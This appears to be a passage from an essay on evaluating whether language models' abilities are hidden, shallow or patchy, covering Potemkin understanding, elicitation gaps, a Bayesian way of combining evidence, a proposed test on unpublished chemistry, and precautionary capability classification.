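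*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses a stricter standard that requires a model to succeed across a whole family of ordering problems. Strong models did reasonably well up to a certain complexity but failed to meet the standard. They could solve more complex problems when they wrote out their reasoning. This result is stronger evidence against the models having a fully general method than against hidden ability, because a skill can be useful well before it works at every length.

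### Defining a concept and using it

The pattern of a model's errors can show whether its correct answers come from the same knowledge as people's correct answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are limited and predictable. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore infer a lot from a few questions.

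Their formal argument uses a function f that marks each possible use of a concept as correct or incorrect, and f\* is the function that marks every use correctly. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that no human with a mistaken f would answer entirely correctly. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its own f differs from f\*. The name refers to the fake villages that supposedly consisted only of facades.

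Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to judge whether examples fitted each concept, create new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

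The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rates were:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Creating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The columns differ for the first task because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled its error rate. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong 50 percent of the time, so a doubled rate of 1 is no better than chance.

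They also asked models to create an example of a concept and later to judge whether it fit that concept. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. The difference suggests that language models do not inevitably contradict themselves in this way.

In an automated version of the test, models wrote questions about concepts from a standard benchmark, answered them and graded the answers. The failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale, which Mancoridis and colleagues describe as a lower bound because a model may wrongly accept its own mistakes. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose grandparents were first cousins are third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. Claude contradicted itself, but a mistake in counting generations doesn't necessarily mean that it misunderstands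 cousins.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the study for having no human baseline. Students can memorise definitions without being able to use them, so this gap may not be unique to models. The objection is serious because the study's argument depends on how people would answer. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but these examples don't show how often people make such errors.

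The post also objects to the doubled scores and halves the rates for all three tasks. That seems to go too far, since the paper states that it doubled only the values for judging examples in this part of the study. Another weakness is that the psychology examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum about overreacting. Experts labelled them, but people may disagree about whether such a post shows a particular bias.

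Several later studies found related gaps in newer models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how often models recognised what a story character knew with how often they used that information to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. The largest gap came from a Llama model that scored 99.4 percent on recognition but 27.5 percent on use. On another benchmark the gap was at most 8.5 points. The researchers partly closed the larger gaps, which suggests that some of the shortfall was an elicitation problem.

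*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical knowledge. The open models recognised 87 to 94 percent of the revisions but fully used only 51 to 68 percent. The gap was smaller for the leading models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing the acceptable answers. With extended reasoning turned off, the gap on one set of problems was 26 points for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus.

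*Agentic Large Language Models* lists Potemkin understanding among the signs of shallowness but concludes that models' understanding in use is real, though uneven and tied to the statistics of their training data. This conclusion is close to the patchy view. Kimi K3 could explain reductions that it seldom predicted, which may be a similar gap in chemistry.

### Replacing the model's decisions

When a model works with tools, testers can replace some of its decisions to see what it contributes. In Rachel, fixed rules completed far fewer routes than GPT-5.5, so the environment alone does not explain GPT-5.5's results. A stronger test would replace the model with a program that looks up the most similar published reaction at each step. If that program did equally well, recall and matching would be enough to explain the model's success.

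Testers can also supply one missing part of the work at a time. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) did this with Minecraft tasks that required agents to discover something and then use it. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 26.0 percent of runs without help, 52.5 percent with a hint about the knowledge it needed, and 64.0 percent with additional help in the discovery stage. The study attributes the failures in the remaining 36 percent to difficulty applying what had been discovered.

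GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Before the hint, all three models failed many tasks that they could complete once they knew what to look for. This supports the idea that ordinary tests can miss ability, but the hint also contributed to the successes. Its exact share depends on the order in which testers supply the help, because a hint may help more or less once the discovery stage is easier.

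### Why a single result is weak evidence

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if there is no other equally good explanation. For example, a model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, which would be a problem with perceiving the letters rather than counting them. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) adds weak prompting and interference from post-training to the possible causes of failure.

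The length of a model's answers can also affect its score. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Asking for brief answers raised the larger models' accuracy from 40.2 to 66.5 percent, so their earlier scores had understated their ability.

Success can also have other explanations, such as leaked answers, a familiar question format or, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes, rules of thumb that work only in a narrow range of situations. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues more broadly that rising benchmark scores are poor evidence of general competence, and that deliberately difficult variations and studies of models' internal workings often reveal weaknesses.

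Even a perfect score may not reflect a sound method. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) gave GPT-5 logic problems called syllogisms and asked it to draw diagrams to support its answers. With one type of wording, GPT-5 answered every problem correctly, but roughly 10 percent of its answers came with incorrect explanations. It may have reached those answers by a sound method and then made a mistake in the diagram, so its actual method remains uncertain.

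Results also change over time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that several scores for leading models on rule-based decisions did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and test program. Testers should therefore record the exact model version and repeat important tests.

### Combining several results

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence that points in different directions. For each result, a tester estimates how likely it would be under each hypothesis and divides one probability by the other:

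likelihood ratio = P(result | hidden ability) / P(result | shallow competence)

A ratio above 1 favours hidden ability, and one below 1 favours shallow competence. If the results are independent under each hypothesis:

new odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose a tester begins with even odds and gets three results. All the probabilities in this example are invented:

| Result | Probability if ability is hidden | Probability if competence is shallow | Ratio |
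|---|---|---|---|
| The model plans routes to new targets | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| It combines known steps in new ways | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Its answers change with the SMILES string | 25% | 75% | 1/3 |

The new odds are 1 × 4 × 3 × 1/3 = 4, or 4 to 1 in favour of hidden ability, which is a probability of 80 percent.

But the first two results may have the same cause. A leaked review article, for instance, could help the model both plan the routes and combine the steps. The first success would then make the second less surprising, even if the model's competence is shallow. Suppose that, given the first success, the second has a probability of 75 percent under hidden ability and 60 percent under shallow competence. Its ratio falls from 3 to 1.25, so the two results together multiply the odds by 4 × 1.25 = 5 instead of 12. The final odds are 5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.67, and the probability of hidden ability is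 about 63 percent.

The final estimate also depends on the starting odds. Someone who initially gave hidden ability a 20 percent chance would end up at 50 percent if the results were independent and at about 29 percent if the first two shared a cause.

The calculation also assumes that only two explanations are possible. Suppose the three results have probabilities of 50, 50 and 60 percent under the patchy view, and all three views start out equally likely. If the results are independent, the probabilities become 57 percent for patchy competence, 34 percent for hidden ability and 9 percent for shallow competence. The evidence still favours hidden ability over shallow competence by 4 to 1, but patchy competence is more likely than either. A test that rules out pure recall can therefore leave the broader claim of hidden ability in doubt.

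### An experiment on unpublished chemistry

A more decisive experiment would test a base model and its post-trained version, such as the two versions of Kimi K2, both with fixed weights. Groups of chemists would supply about 80 target molecules whose syntheses they had completed but not published. They would keep the targets out of online services and seal their own routes before testing began.

Before seeing any model's answers, other chemists would identify the main difficulty in each target and divide the 80 targets into two groups of 40. The important reaction would have many close precedents in one group and few in the other. The groups should be equally difficult for human experts, as far as the chemists can judge.

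The post-trained model would first take an ordinary test, with one short prompt and one answer. It would then try again with a fixed set of offline tools, a generous token limit and the same number of attempts for every target. Each target would appear as a standard SMILES string, as two reordered SMILES strings and as a systematic name. Running a lookup program and a set of simple rules with the same tools would show how much recall and the environment could achieve without the model.

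Testers would need to approach the base model differently. They could show it worked examples, sample many continuations, and compare the probabilities it assigns to several plausible next steps. If light fine-tuning were necessary, excess description length could help indicate whether the training had taught the skill or revealed it.

Laboratory work would be the slowest part, so chemists might test only the key step of each proposed route, using a simplified molecule where the full intermediate would take too long to make. They would mix the model's steps with steps from the lookup program and from human experts, and the people running the reactions would not know the source of each step. They would make the same number of attempts to find working conditions for each step, because a reaction can fail in one solvent and work in another.

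The groups need to be fairly large. If 60 percent of the familiar steps worked and 30 percent of the unfamiliar ones did, the difference would be 30 percentage points. With 40 steps in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about 11 points, so it would be hard to attribute to chance. With 10 steps in each group, the standard error would be about 21 points, and the result would be much less convincing.

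The researchers would have to agree in advance on what each result would mean:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The ordinary test misses many successes, the unfamiliar steps work about as often as the familiar ones, and notation hardly matters | hidden ability |
| The model does well on familiar steps, but falls to the level of the lookup program on unfamiliar ones or when the notation changes | shallow competence |
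| The model does well on some types of unfamiliar reaction and poorly on others, however testers ask | patchy competence |
| The base model fails in thousands of attempts, but the post-trained model succeeds on unfamiliar steps | real ability that post-training probably created |

If the base model also found the unfamiliar steps more often than chance, the ability probably came from pretraining. If both models failed, that would count against hidden ability in these reactions, though better elicitation might still change the result. If the model did equally well in the ordinary test and the full one, its ability might be real, but it wouldn't have been hidden.

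### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Developers sometimes have to act before such experiments are possible. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use outside tools and data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* classifies it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The threshold for High capability is that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold and was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports the same explanation from Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the same rationale for the reasoning version of the company's next major model.

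This is a lower standard of proof than a scientific claim requires, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose that leaving out necessary safeguards would be 20 times as costly as adding unnecessary ones. If p is the probability that the capability exists, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when:

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. The decision would be the same at a probability of 63 or 80 percent, although the difference would matter to a researcher trying to establish what the model can do. For the same reason, a precautionary classification is not independent evidence that a model has the capability.
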